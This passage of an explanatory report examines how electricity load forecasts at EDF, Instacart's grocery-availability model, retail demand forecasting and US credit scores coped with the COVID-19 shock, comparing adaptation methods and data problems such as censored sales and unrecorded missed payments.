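where ρ is the ratio of French to Italian consumption. On 16 and 17 March, this correction cut the RMSE from 3,005 MW to 1,984 MW. The Kalman filter with a marked break only reached 2,674 MW on those two days.

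The Italian correction later made the forecasts worse. Italian consumption recovered faster than French consumption during the second month, but the correction still tracked Italian consumption. From 16 April to 7 June, the corrected model's MAPE was 6.09%, nearly twice that of the unmodified model. Fine-tuning the corrected model on French data as well reduced the MAPE to 1.72%. Over the whole first month, however, this combination was no more accurate than fine-tuning on French data alone, so the Italian correction helped only in the first days.

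### How a poor forecaster improved the mix

Obst and colleagues also combined 12 forecasts in a weighted average. This method is called expert aggregation because each forecasting model in the mix counts as an "expert":

ŷ = p₁ŷ₁ + p₂ŷ₂ + … + p₁₂ŷ₁₂

The weights p are never negative and add up to 1. After each observation, an algorithm gives more weight to the experts that have improved the mix so far. It is designed to keep regret low, meaning the mix should do little worse than the best choice in hindsight.

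One deliberately crude expert ran the standard model as if every day were a Saturday. By itself, it had a MAPE of 6.09% in the first month, worse than the unmodified model. But adding it to the mix of experts lowered the mix's MAPE from 3.01%, which was higher than the best single expert's, to 2.54%, the lowest of any method.

The Saturday expert helped because it forecast too little load early in the lockdown, while the other experts forecast too much. Suppose the true load is 46 GW, a typical expert forecasts 50 and the Saturday expert forecasts 40. A mix with 60% weight on the typical expert and 40% on the Saturday expert gives 46. If every expert forecasts 49 or 50, no mix can reach 46, because a weighted average lies between the lowest and highest forecasts.

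The Saturday expert probably underestimated load because the model had learned that load drops from Friday to Saturday, and it applied that drop every day to a load that was already low. The expert was no longer useful once the other methods had adjusted, and in the last period the mix was slightly more accurate without it.

| Method (MAPE) | Before lockdown | 16 March–15 April | 16 April–7 June |
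|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.10% | 5.44% | 5.59% |
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Standard model with ARIMA correction | 1.34% | 4.28% | 2.65% |
| Multipliers refitted daily, recent days counting more | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Kalman filter, Q = 0 | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter, Q = 0, break marked | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Kalman filter, Q from earlier years | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
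| Kalman filter, Q from earlier years, break marked | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Italian correction | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Italian correction and fine-tuning | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |
| Every day a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Mix without the Saturday expert | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Mix with the Saturday expert | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

### From a retrospective test to live forecasting

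These figures probably overstate how well the methods would have worked at the time. Obst and colleagues ran the tests afterwards using observed temperatures, whereas forecasters working at the time would have had only predicted ones. This affects all the methods, so it changes the size of their errors more than their ranking.

Hindsight about the lockdown gave some methods an advantage. The best Kalman filters depended on the date of the break. The official start of the lockdown was public knowledge, but the researchers chose the day before because the data showed that consumption had already changed. They also added the Saturday expert after seeing that load curves had begun to resemble a Saturday's.

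*Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) compared grid operators' forecasts from April 2019 and April 2020. In California, the forecasts were 1.28% too high in 2019 and 5.39% too high in 2020, even though by then people had largely been at home for over a month and staff had adjusted the forecasts by hand. In Germany, the error shrank, with forecasts going from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high.

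A competition in early 2021 provided a fairer test of the French methods. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition on Post-covid Day-ahead Electricity Load*, by the winners, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021), describes how competitors forecast the load of an undisclosed place 16 to 40 hours ahead for 30 days. They received new data each day and had to use weather forecasts. The winning forecasts were off by an average of 10.84 MW, or about 1% of the average load of 1.1 GW.

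De Vilmarest and Goude also tested VIKING, a Kalman filter that estimates Q and σ² as it runs, so no one has to specify the date of the break. It reduced the average error of their additive model from 22.7 MW to 12.7 MW. A filter with Q set to zero except at a break in March 2020 had an average error of 28.4 MW, which was worse than the model's error without adaptation. However, the researchers improved VIKING after the competition, so its result also benefits from some hindsight.

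During the competition, de Vilmarest and Goude repeatedly changed their method by hand. On one day, for example, they relied entirely on the model that had done best in the previous week. They later calculated that without these changes their error would have been 10.51 MW, slightly lower than it actually was. This shows that human correction, the safeguard EDF relied on in 2020, can also make forecasts worse.

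### Adding data on people's movements

Mobile phone data can indicate that offices are empty, which calendar and temperature data cannot. In 2020, Google and Apple published daily indices of how much people were moving around, based on location data and requests for directions. Chen and colleagues used these indices to forecast load in 12 American and European regions, including France.

One study compared four neural networks for forecasting electricity demand in each of 12 regions, including France. The first was trained on data from 2018 and 2019, and the second only on the weeks from 15 February to 30 April 2020. The third used the same weeks plus mobility data, and the fourth also shared part of its structure with networks for similar regions. In the first half of May, their mean absolute percentage errors for France were 22.71%, 8.31%, 5.93% and 4.1%, respectively. Training on recent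 weeks alone reduced the error in five regions and increased it in seven, including Boston, where it rose from 6.55% to 15.26%. The third network had a lower error than the first two in all 12 regions.

Even the best network had a larger error than EDF's unmodified model had between 16 April and 7 June, although the two studies used different test days and weather data. Part of the improvement for France may therefore be due to how inaccurate the original network was.

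Retraining was also disappointing in New York City. In *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems*, Ruan, Yu and colleagues (2021) tested a random forest, a model that averages the answers of many decision trees. Its MAPE was 2.84% before 21 March 2020 and 8.20% from then until the end of June. Updating the forest with new observations left the error at 8.20%. Adding a correction based on the previous day's mobility data reduced it to 6.15%, and a similar correction based on electricity prices reduced it to 6.58%, so much of the gain may come from fitting any reasonable correction to the model's recent errors. However, a correction based on the number of COVID-19 cases increased the error to 8.93%.

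A retrained forest can work well if it learns only from the new situation. *Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting* describes a test in which researchers kept a French additive model unchanged and retrained a random forest every day to predict that model's errors since the start of the lockdown. The forest's inputs included an index of government restrictions and Google's mobility data, which arrived almost a week late. From 16 March to 11 May, this cut the MAPE from 4.82% to 2.41%, and combining forecasts for 12 French regions reduced it to 2.08%. The French forest learned only from lockdown data, whereas in New York years of old data probably outweighed the few weeks of new observations.

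Mobility data are also of little use at the start of a lockdown, because a model needs some examples before it can learn how a sudden drop in mobility affects demand. Wang and Wang used a simpler method for the New York grid, training a neural network only on weekend data from before the stay-at-home order. This reduced its mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) over the ten weeks after the order from 5.32% to 3.85%. When they instead added mobility data and retrained the network every week, the MAPE was 5.21%.

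### The energy crisis of 2022–23

French demand fell sharply again in the winter of 2022–23, when energy prices had soared, many nuclear plants were out of service, and the government was asking people to save energy. Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023), in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, estimate that demand was 10.6% lower than expected from the weather and the calendar. The drop was about as large as in the first lockdown but lasted much longer. It also had no official start date, and demand declined gradually between early September and 10 October.

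The methods from 2020 worked well in this crisis, even though nobody marked a break. The standard additive model had a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 3.5%. A Kalman filter reduced it to 1.9%, and both VIKING and a mix of forecasts reached 1.8%.

Doumèche and colleagues then added mobile network data from Orange, a French telephone company, to estimate how many people were travelling to work. This reduced the MAPE of the standard model from 3.5% to 3.3% and that of the mix from 1.8% to 1.6%. Regular updating helped the standard model far more than the phone data did.

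Orange's phone data would take a few days to prepare, and the researchers did not test how much this delay would reduce the data's value. Google stopped updating its mobility reports in mid-October 2022, just after French demand had fallen, so a model that relied on them would have lost an input in the middle of the crisis.

Daily updating can't solve the problem for forecasts made months in advance. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (Zimmermann and Ziel, 2024) tests forecasts for periods of up to a year in 24 European countries. Its model assumes that recent changes in the level of demand will persist. In many countries, this assumption helped less during the first lockdowns, and adding information about the lockdowns made the forecasts more accurate.

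### Large pretrained models

Developers now also offer large forecasting models pretrained on data from many fields. These models can forecast a series they have never seen without further training, which is known as zero-shot forecasting. In principle, training on many kinds of sudden change could help them in a disaster. The results for electricity in 2026 are mixed, and most provide little evidence about disasters.

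*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Time Series Foundation Models for Electrical Load Forecasting* (2026) reports that three pretrained MOIRAI models beat two simpler methods at every level from single buildings to whole countries. But *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) found zero-shot errors from 7.7% to more than 14% for solar power, wind power and load, and concluded that these were far too high for running a grid.

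The pretrained model Chronos-2 was also clearly worse at forecasting French load than models fitted to French data, according to *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting* (2026). Its largest errors came on public holidays and during cold spells. The holiday errors suggest that it would also struggle with a lockdown, since both close many workplaces on weekdays. A lockdown could be even harder to forecast, because Chronos-2 had the holiday dates among its inputs and calendars don't list lockdowns in advance.

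To find out how such models perform in a disaster, researchers have to measure their errors during the disaster separately. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) does this for several methods, including two pretrained models, on French load before, during and after the first lockdown. Only 56 of the 746 test days fall within the lockdown, so a model could do badly on all of them and still have a good average. A pretrained model's training data may also include electricity use from the spring of 2020, in which case a good result for the lockdown would not show that the model could handle a new kind of disaster.

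## Grocery stock predictions during the panic buying of 2020

In March 2020, people stockpiled toilet paper, hand sanitiser and flour, and the software that predicts stock or orders goods had to work from the resulting till records. Tills record what customers bought but not what they looked for and couldn't find. This makes them less useful in a crisis than electricity meters, which kept recording how much power people wanted during the French lockdown.

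### What Instacart's model predicts

Instacart is a North American grocery delivery company that owns neither the stores nor their stock. Customers order through its app, and workers called shoppers collect the goods from a store. A model predicts, for every product in every store, the probability that a shopper will find it.

Best Practice AI's *Instacart predicts availability of 200 million grocery items every 30 minutes* quotes the company's original description of the model. Every ordered item became a training example, which the shopper labelled "found" or "not found". A shopper could fail to find an item because it was out of stock or because the store had moved it to another aisle. According to Instacart, the model's inputs include the store's location, the item's purchase history, and the time of day and day of the week when shoppers picked it. Retailers also sent stock data, but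 only about once a day, and an item could sell out within hours.

Instacart's app uses stock predictions to hide items, suggest replacements and decide which store to send a shopper to. If a prediction is too high, the customer orders something that isn't there, the shopper wastes time looking for it and the retailer loses a sale. If it is too low, the app may hide something that is on the shelf. The company found that customers who received everything they ordered were twice as likely to order again as those whose shoppers found few of the items, and the difference was larger for new customers.

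Hiding an item also stops the model from getting new labels for it. Nobody can order the item, so no shopper looks for it, and the model needs other evidence to predict that the item is back in stock.

### The fall from 93% to 61%

Instacart's predictions became much less reliable from mid-March 2020. Vanian (2020) reports in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that the metric Instacart used to evaluate the model fell from 93% to 61%. By early June it had recovered to about 85%. The drop was mainly due to concept shift. An item with the same purchase history, in the same store at the same hour, was now much less likely to be on the shelf.

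The metric was probably what Instacart calls its "found rate", which measures how often an item is on the shelf where it should be, although Vanian treats it as a measure of accuracy. Instacart's chief technology officer, Mark Schaaf, said in Progressive Grocer's *Instacart Has Algorithms for Avocados* that the found rate was usually above 90% before the pandemic and dropped to 60% in late March.

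The found rate depends on both what the store has in stock and what the model predicts. Suppose customers want 100 different items and the store has only 60 of them. If the app shows all 100, shoppers find 60%. If the model identifies 30 of the 40 missing items and the app hides them, customers order the other 70 and shoppers find 60 of those, or 86%. But if the app hid 39 of the missing items and 40 of those in stock, the rate would reach 95% and customers would receive only 20 items, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that customers are better off. And because the rate depends partly on stock, the fall to 61% doesn't mean that 39% of the model's predictions were wrong.

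### How Instacart repaired the model

According to Vanian, Instacart made three changes. It cut the model's training data from several weeks of shoppers' reports to ten days at most. It also recalculated the predictions every hour instead of every three hours, which let them reflect newer information without changing what the model had learned. Finally, engineers retuned the model's hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose because training does not set them.

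Instacart's own figures differ slightly. In the company's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, Schaaf said that the model had used the last 30 days of data and now used one week, or even three days. Schaaf also said that Instacart had doubled how often it ran the model, to once an hour, which implies that it had previously run every two hours.

Meanwhile, Instacart changed its app to remove items that were probably out of stock from search results, so a customer looking for baking yeast in early April might not have seen any. It marked other items "out of stock" and applied each retailer's purchase limits. These changes and fuller shelves can raise the found rate even if the model is no better, so retraining may account for only part of the recovery to 85%. Schaaf later told Progressive Grocer that the rate was back above 90%.

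### How much old data to keep

Sharath Rao, Instacart's machine learning director, described the choice of training period to Vanian as a trade-off between the volume of data and its freshness. An invented example shows both sides. Before a wave of panic buying, shoppers found a certain brand of flour 90% of the time. Afterwards they find it 30% of the time. A simple model predicts the average found rate over the last n days. If the break happened d days ago, and d is no more than n, the share of new data in the window is d/n, and the prediction is too high by

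(1 − d/n) × 60 percentage points.

Seven days after the break, a 28-day window holds 25% new data and gives a prediction of 75%. A 10-day window holds 70% new data and gives 48%, which is still too high but much closer to the true value.

The disadvantage of the shorter window is that its average is noisier. If each day supplies the same amount of independent data, the random error of an average over n days is proportional to 1/√n, so the 10-day window is √(28/10), or about 1.7, times as noisy as the 28-day one. The last column of the table assumes that shoppers look for the flour once a day and that the true rate is steady at 90%.

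| Window | Share of new data, day 7 | Prediction, day 7 (truth: 30%) | Typical random error in ordinary times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 25% | 75% | 6 points |
| 10 days | 70% | 48% | 9 points |
| 3 days | 100% | 30% | 17 points |

A week after the break, the old data cause far more error than the noise. After 28 days, all three windows contain only new data, and the longest is the most accurate if nothing else has changed. In 2020, conditions had often changed again by then. Vanian reports that in early June the protests over the killing of George Floyd affected shopping patterns, whether grocery stores were open and how well stocked they were. For one set of French online sales, *Forecasting Sales Profiles of Products in an Exceptional Context* identifies three phases in the first 17 weeks of the year: normal buying, a huge drop and a steady recovery.

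A retailer can use both old and new data. Adulyasak, Cohen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* that some buying habits persist through a pandemic, such as buying buns with hot dogs. They suggest dividing past records into the time before the pandemic, the waves of panic buying and the calmer period afterwards, then sampling from each and adjusting the proportions until the model performs well. EDF's researchers used Kalman filters and mixtures of forecasts, which also keep old knowledge while reacting to new data.

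### What Instacart changed later

In 2023, Instacart described a new model that no longer relied on one window for everything. It has three parts:

- The general part estimates how often shoppers normally find an item, using between 7 and 180 days of data.
- The trending part measures how far the last half-day to 30 days have departed from that norm.
- The real-time part starts from the latest report on the item. If a shopper has just found the shelf empty, it estimates from past restocking times how soon the item will return.

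The general part uses the most local and recent data that give a large enough sample. A week of reports from one store may be enough for bananas, while a rare product may need 180 days of reports from the whole country. This addresses the noise problem in the flour example, because a short window is noisy only if it contains few observations.

Instacart makes real-time predictions and hourly updates only for the roughly 1% of items that have a report from the previous ten hours. It updates the rest once a day, and says this schedule cut computing costs by about 80%.

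Instacart also made it easier to react without retraining the model. The app shows an item only if its predicted probability of being in stock is above a threshold. Prescott explains in *Instacart's Item Availability Architecture* that staff can raise or lower this threshold by a fixed amount for a particular region, retailer or type of product. If the usual threshold were 0.5 and staff added 0.2 for baby formula, the app would show formula only when its probability was above 0.7. Instacart adjusted the threshold for formula during a real shortage, without affecting other products. This works immediately, whereas the model adapts only after many new observations. However, changing the threshold affects only which items customers see and doesn't correct the predictions.

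### Why sales are not demand

Instacart's shoppers reported empty shelves directly. Most retail forecasting models learn from sales, which can't exceed the stock:

recorded sales = min(demand, stock).

When a store runs out of a product, its sales records no longer show how much customers wanted to buy. Statisticians call this hidden demand "censored". A model trained on such records can mistake a shortage for low demand. For example, if a bakery runs out of flour and sells less bread, the model would predict that customers want less bread.

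Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *FreshRetailNet-50K*, measured the effect of stockouts on sales forecasts, using hourly records of 863 fresh and frozen products from 898 stores in 18 Chinese cities. The data come from the spring of 2024, when there was no panic buying, but the share of products out of stock still rose from under 2% after the morning delivery to 26% by 8 p.m. At times when nothing had run out, the forecasts of a neural network trained on raw sales were 7.37% too low overall and 11.46% too low for the best-selling products.

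The researchers then estimated what customers would have bought while the shelves were empty and trained the network on those figures. Its forecasts were then 0.57% to 2.77% too high, depending on how they made the estimates. The correction could make forecasts for slow-selling products worse, moving them from 1.72% too low to as much as 9.16% too high.

Panic buying also makes sales before the shelf empties too high to predict later demand. Suppose a shop's customers use 100 packs of toilet paper a week. In the first week of a panic they want 300, but the shop has 180 and sells them all. The next week it has none, so it records zero sales. When deliveries resume, customers with full cupboards buy only 40. A model trained on these three weeks would have sales figures of 180, 0 and 40, none of which is close to the usual 100.

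In *Post-script*, Fildes, Kolassa and Ma (2022) therefore advise retailers to mark zero sales during a shortage, and the panic purchases before it, as uninformative. They consider it harder to tell temporary changes from lasting ones. People probably won't keep hoarding olive oil whenever it is on special offer, but they may keep buying more hand sanitiser than before. Retraining on a temporary change can do more harm than good. Airbnb's *How we knew COVID was over* similarly says of the company's own forecasts that leaving a model alone after an inaccurate forecast is correct more often than people think.

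### How automatic orders amplify a surge

When software uses forecasts to place orders, a surge in demand can spread to other companies. On 14 March 2020, Georgia Tech's *COVID-19 and Grocery Supply Chains* warned retailers against automated ordering systems that treat panic buying as a real change in demand. These systems could start a bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more at each step away from the customer. Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*, analyse two of its causes, demand forecasting and the delay between ordering goods and receiving them.

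In an invented example, a shop sells 100 packs of toilet paper a week. Its software forecasts demand as the average of the last four weeks' sales and aims to have two weeks' worth in stock or on order. Each week it replaces what the shop sold and adjusts for any change in the forecast:

order = sales + 2 × (new forecast − old forecast).

One week, customers buy 180 packs. The forecast rises from 100 to 120, so the shop orders 180 + 40 = 220 packs from its wholesaler. The wholesaler's software follows the same rule, so its forecast rises from 100 to 130 and it orders 220 + 60 = 280 packs from the factory. An 80% rise in sales has become a 180% rise in orders to the factory.

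Customers go back to buying 100 packs a week. Four weeks after the surge, that week drops out of the averages and both forecasts fall. The shop orders only 60 packs, and the wholesaler has so many that it orders none.

A shorter window makes this worse. If both companies used only the last week's figures, the shop would order 340 packs in the week of the surge and the wholesaler would order 820. Instacart could shorten its window without this side effect because its model predicted what was on the shelves and did not order stock. A retailer that shortened the window in its ordering software might have worsened shortages and gluts further up the supply chain.

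*Impact of COVID-19 on The Bullwhip Effect Across U.S. Industries* (Saricioglu, Erol Genevois and Cedolin, 2025) used data on manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers and found that the pandemic significantly amplified the bullwhip effect, though by different amounts in different industries. Data for whole industries can't separate the effect of forecasting software from that of worried managers who ordered extra by hand. More detailed retail evidence comes from before the pandemic, in a study described by Lehigh University. Researchers examined the bullwhip effect at a Chinese supermarket chain using interviews with managers and records of 3,251 products in 73 stores over 1,370 days. Neither study shows how much a machine learning model added to a surge in 2020.

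By September 2021, Fildes and colleagues had found no published research on how COVID-19 affected forecasting at individual retailers. They suspected that retailers' forecasters had been too busy to work with academics.

### Other retail and fraud-detection systems

Most other accounts from 2020 come from companies describing their own systems or those of their clients, and few include any measure of error. *How Consumers' Weird Pandemic Buying Behavior Is Messing Up AI Models* (Heaven, 2020) cites a vice president of the AI consultancy Pactera Edge, who said that bulk orders had broken the inventory system of a company supplying sauces to Indian retailers. Pactera Edge gave no figures, and it had a commercial interest in the story because it was helping to fix the system. The food delivery company DoorDash also reported, in *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19* (Cai,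 2020), that the pandemic had affected the accuracy of its demand forecasts.

At the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, software recommends clothes to human stylists, who decide what to send each customer. Pressman (2020), in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*, reports that sales of leggings, yoga pants and similar clothes rose by 350% in one quarter. The stylists had to anticipate what customers wanted because the recommendations had not yet adjusted to the change. The stylists apparently worked as a safeguard, although the company published no comparison of their choices with the software's.

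Some analytics managers interviewed for MIT Sloan Management Review's *Data Science, Quarantined* said their companies had put demand-forecasting models on hold and used moving averages or the previous day's shipments instead. One manager said the models "didn't handle eight weeks of zeros very well". Another company reused models it had built for hurricanes. Fildes and colleagues accept that human judgement had to replace models for many products at first, but warn against abandoning all models too early, because some patterns, such as seasonal ones, may persist.

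David Excell, the founder of Featurespace, which sells software for detecting card fraud, told Heaven that the pandemic had not affected its models too badly. People were making fewer expensive purchases and fewer purchases in new places, the kinds that usually raise suspicion. Engineers only had to adjust for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools. The explanation is plausible, because customers' behaviour had shifted towards what the software already classified as normal. But this too is a vendor's claim, without figures for missed fraud or false alarms.

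Adulyasak and colleagues cite research in which AI-based planning helped the Chinese online retailer JD.com raise its in-stock rate for essential products by 50% in February 2020, just after the first outbreak. They do not give the starting rate or compare the system with a simpler one, so the figure is weak evidence that the AI caused the increase.

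## Credit scores when missed payments were not recorded

A credit score estimates how likely a person is to repay debts. Lenders use it to decide whom to lend to, how much and at what interest rate. In April 2020, unemployment in the United States reached 14.8%, yet credit scores rose that spring and kept rising. One reason was that Congress had kept many missed payments off credit records to protect borrowers.

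### How a credit score works

American lenders report their customers' debts and payments to credit bureaus. Companies such as Equifax and FICO use past records to build models that score each borrower. *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* (Goodman, Li and colleagues, 2021) lists the main inputs as payment history, loan balances and credit utilisation, the share of a credit card's limit that the borrower has used. *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak* (Kowalik, Liu and Wang, 2021) describes the Equifax score as a prediction of whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within the next 24 months. It can therefore take two years to find out whether a prediction was correct.

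FICO scores run from 300 to 850. Researchers at the Federal Reserve usually call a score below 620 "subprime", one from 620 to 719 "near prime" and anything higher "prime".

Designers often scale a score so that a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. If that number is 20, then

score = A + (20 / ln 2) × ln(odds)

where A is a constant and the odds are the number of borrowers who repay for each one who defaults. At odds of 20 to 1, one borrower in 21 defaults, or 4.8%. With 20 more points, the odds are 40 to 1 and the default rate is 2.4%. A score can go wrong by putting borrowers in the wrong order, or by keeping them in the right order while implying the wrong odds.

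### Unpaid loans reported as current

Forbearance is an agreement to pause or reduce payments on a loan. Under the CARES Act of March 2020, people in financial difficulty because of COVID-19 could pause payments on a federally backed mortgage for up to a year, and federal agencies later extended this limit to as much as 18 months. The government automatically paused payments on its own student loans. Lenders can normally report a loan in forbearance as past due, but the act required them to report it as current if the borrower had been up to date when the forbearance began.

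By May 2020, 7% of mortgages were in forbearance, according to *Keeping Borrowers Current in a Pandemic* (2021), a post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog. *What Happens during Mortgage Forbearance?* (2021), from the same blog, found that 30 to 40% of borrowers in forbearance still made their payment in any given month, apparently treating forbearance as insurance.

About 8% of the mortgages that entered forbearance by May 2020 were already delinquent, meaning the borrower had fallen behind. The records used to calculate credit scores soon showed most of these as current, in some cases without any payment. Yet the companies that collected the payments still correctly reported such loans to mortgage investors as delinquent.

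In Liberty Street Economics' *What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (2021), New York Fed economists report that the credit scores of mortgage borrowers who took forbearance rose by an average of 14 points in the year from March 2020, while those of other mortgage borrowers rose by 7. Those with subprime scores gained 57 points. Some of that gain is probably ordinary recovery, since unusually low scores tend to rise later.

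The student-loan pause also raised credit scores. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), the median score of borrowers who had been delinquent on a student loan in 2019 rose from 501 to 575 within a year, because the government had marked their loans as current.

Scores also rose across the whole population. Fortune (2021) reported that the average FICO score reached a record 716 in April 2021, eight points higher than a year earlier. Goodman and colleagues found that the gains were concentrated among people with the lowest scores. Household scores rose as much in the six months after March 2020 as they had in the three years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, according to Kowalik and colleagues. Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024) calculated in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration on Subprime Auto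 Loan* that the share of people with subprime scores fell from about 23% to 18% during the pandemic.

### Forbearance or lower card debt

Federal Reserve researchers disagreed about the cause. Goodman and colleagues, at the Board in Washington, concluded that forbearance was largely responsible. They pointed out that among people with low scores, delinquency had dropped most on mortgages and student loans, the two kinds of debt for which the law required forbearance.

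Kowalik and colleagues, at the Boston Fed, thought scores rose mainly because people had paid down their credit cards. A fall of 10 percentage points in credit utilisation was associated with a rise of about 9 points in a household's score. They estimated that lower utilisation explained about 30% of the rise in the second quarter of 2020 for the tenth of households with the lowest scores, and 40 to 45% for the rest.

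They also measured how much forbearance protected each household's credit score. In 2019, missing a quarter's mortgage payments lowered the score of a household with no other delinquencies by about 14 points. In 2020, under forbearance, it lowered the score by about 1 point. But fewer than 2% of all households were in mortgage forbearance and not paying. If each of them had lost 13 more points, the average score would have risen by 4.1 points instead of 4.4 between March and June 2020.

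This calculation understates the total effect of forbearance. It leaves out student loans, and it covers only households whose mortgages were current before the pandemic, so it misses the delinquent loans that lenders relabelled. Forbearance also helped people pay down card debt. The New York Fed found that mortgage borrowers who had taken forbearance cut their card debt by 23% in a year, compared with 15% for other mortgage borrowers, so the two explanations overlap. Even the Boston estimate leaves more than half of the rise to other causes.

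The cause matters to a lender because owing less on its cards improves a household's position, at least until it borrows again, but having an unpaid mortgage appear as current does not.

### Two errors from one missing record

Suppose a borrower stops paying a mortgage in June 2020, but the credit record still shows the loan as current. When the borrower applies for a car loan in July, their credit score is too high because one of its inputs, the mortgage's payment status, does not reflect the missed payments.

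The size of this error depends on how the score is scaled. If 20 points double the odds of repayment, 14 points that have nothing to do with risk overstate the odds by a factor of

2^(14/20) = 1.62.

A borrower whose true odds of repaying are 20 to 1 then appears to have odds of 32.5 to 1. On 10,000 such loans, the lender expects about 300 defaults and gets about 480.

The real error could be smaller or larger than this. Scores for borrowers outside forbearance also rose, by 7 points on average. If those 7 points reflected a real fall in risk for everyone, only the other 7 of the 14 points were spurious, and the factor is 1.27. For people who had stopped paying, the error was probably more than 14 points, because their scores would normally have fallen.

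Unrecorded missed payments also produce wrong labels for evaluating and training models. Suppose a score calculated in June 2019 predicts whether a borrower will fall behind by June 2021. If the borrower misses payments that aren't recorded, an analyst checking the prediction will find no sign that the borrower fell behind. The analyst may conclude that the old model was too pessimistic, and a new model trained on the same records will learn to rate similar borrowers as safe.

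Unrecorded missed payments can distort the ranking of borrowers as well as their estimated odds of default. If 100 of 1,000 low-score borrowers stop paying and 20 of 1,000 high-score borrowers do, the low-score group is five times as risky. But if forbearance hides 60 of the defaults in the first group and 5 in the second, the records show 40 defaults against 15, and the low-score group looks only 2.7 times as risky. In practice, nearly 30% of mortgage borrowers with low scores entered forbearance at some point in the first year, and those with the highest scores were the least likely to enter it.

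The input error ends when lenders start reporting missed payments again, but the label error lasts as long as developers train models on records from those years.

Credit data also had problems unrelated to relabelling. One was concept shift. If someone used a government stimulus payment to pay a car loan, the record is correct, but the same person might default in a recession without such payments. Some outcomes are also missing because lenders never made the loans. The Federal Reserve (2022) found that new car loans to people with the lowest scores fell sharply at the start of the pandemic, and examined how much this explained why so few car loans went bad.

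### Whether scores still ranked borrowers correctly

FICO expected its score to keep ranking borrowers well by risk through the pandemic, as it had in earlier downturns, but warned lenders that the odds of repayment at each score could shift substantially. In its slides, FICO (2020) added that after a recession these odds may take some time to return to their earlier level.

Prosperity Now's *From Scores to Signals*, a report hosted by the score maker VantageScore, later found that VantageScore 4.0 and an older FICO score both ranked mortgage borrowers consistently during the pandemic, and that VantageScore separated risky borrowers from safe ones more widely. VantageScore and FICO both have a commercial interest in such findings.

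The best independent test comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. Its *Credit card delinquencies are higher than in 2019* tracked cards by the year lenders issued them. Roughly 8% of the cards from 2016 had become seriously delinquent after about four years. Cards from 2021 reached 8% in just over two years, and cards from 2022 in less than two.

CFPB then compared borrowers by rank instead of score, where rank is the percentage of all consumers with a lower score. The average person who opened a new card had a rank of about 50 between 2014 and 2019, but only 42 in 2021. Scores had risen overall, so a given score now meant a lower rank. When CFPB reweighted the new cards to match the mix of ranks in 2016–19, the difference in delinquency almost disappeared.

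The score makers were therefore largely right that scores still ranked borrowers correctly, at least for new card customers, but a lender who relied on the old odds would have underestimated the risk. If every score rises by 14 points, a lender that accepts the top 60% of applicants chooses the same people as before, but one that accepts everyone above 620 lends to riskier people. CFPB could not tell whether lenders had made this mistake or had knowingly taken on more risk. Its test also averages over wide groups, so it could miss a small number of borrowers in forbearance whom the score had ranked too high.

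Fox Business' *Loan delinquencies could be early sign of economic trouble*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that credit cards and personal loans opened in mid-2021 went bad at the rate once typical of scores 25 points lower. For car loans the gap was 10 points. If a 20-point drop in score doubles the odds of a loan going bad, the odds at a given score had risen by a factor of about 2.4 for credit cards and personal loans and 1.4 for car loans.

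Sánchez and Mori (2023), in *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise*, studied people whose credit scores had recently risen above 600. Those who crossed 600 during the pandemic later fell behind on their credit cards more often, relative to the population, than those who crossed it in earlier years. This fits the CFPB's result, because when all scores rise, crossing 600 moves a person up the ranking by less.

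Driscoll and colleagues provide a way to check how credit scores ranked car loans. They sorted the loans of late 2023 first by the borrower's score a year earlier and then by the borrower's score at the end of 2019.

| Car loans, third quarter of 2023 | Share of balances, recent score | Delinquency rate, recent score | Share of balances, 2019 score | Delinquency rate, 2019 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
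| Subprime | 16.9% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 10.4% |
| Near prime | 28.5% | 2.6% | 31.6% | 2.5% |
| Prime | 54.6% | 0.3% | 44.4% | 0.4% |

With the recent scores, the subprime group held 17% of the balances and about 74% of the delinquent ones. With the 2019 scores, it held 24% of the balances and about 72% of the delinquent ones. The recent scores, which had passed through the pandemic, therefore still identified risky borrowers better than the 2019 scores did. The age difference weakens this evidence, since a recent score should beat one that is nearly four years old in any period. The table also shows why the subprime delinquency rate is a poor guide to the economy. It was 15.2% partly because many of the safer borrowers had left the group.

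Relief seems to have lowered the real risk on mortgages. In 2021, New York Fed economists estimated that if every borrower still in forbearance and not paying defaulted, serious mortgage delinquency would rise from 0.9% to about 3.8%. They expected the true figure to be lower, and many borrowers had already left forbearance by selling homes that had gained in value. In early 2025, the rate at which mortgages became seriously delinquent was still low, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025). Card debt is not backed by a house that the borrower could sell, and stimulus payments helped card borrowers only until the money was spent.

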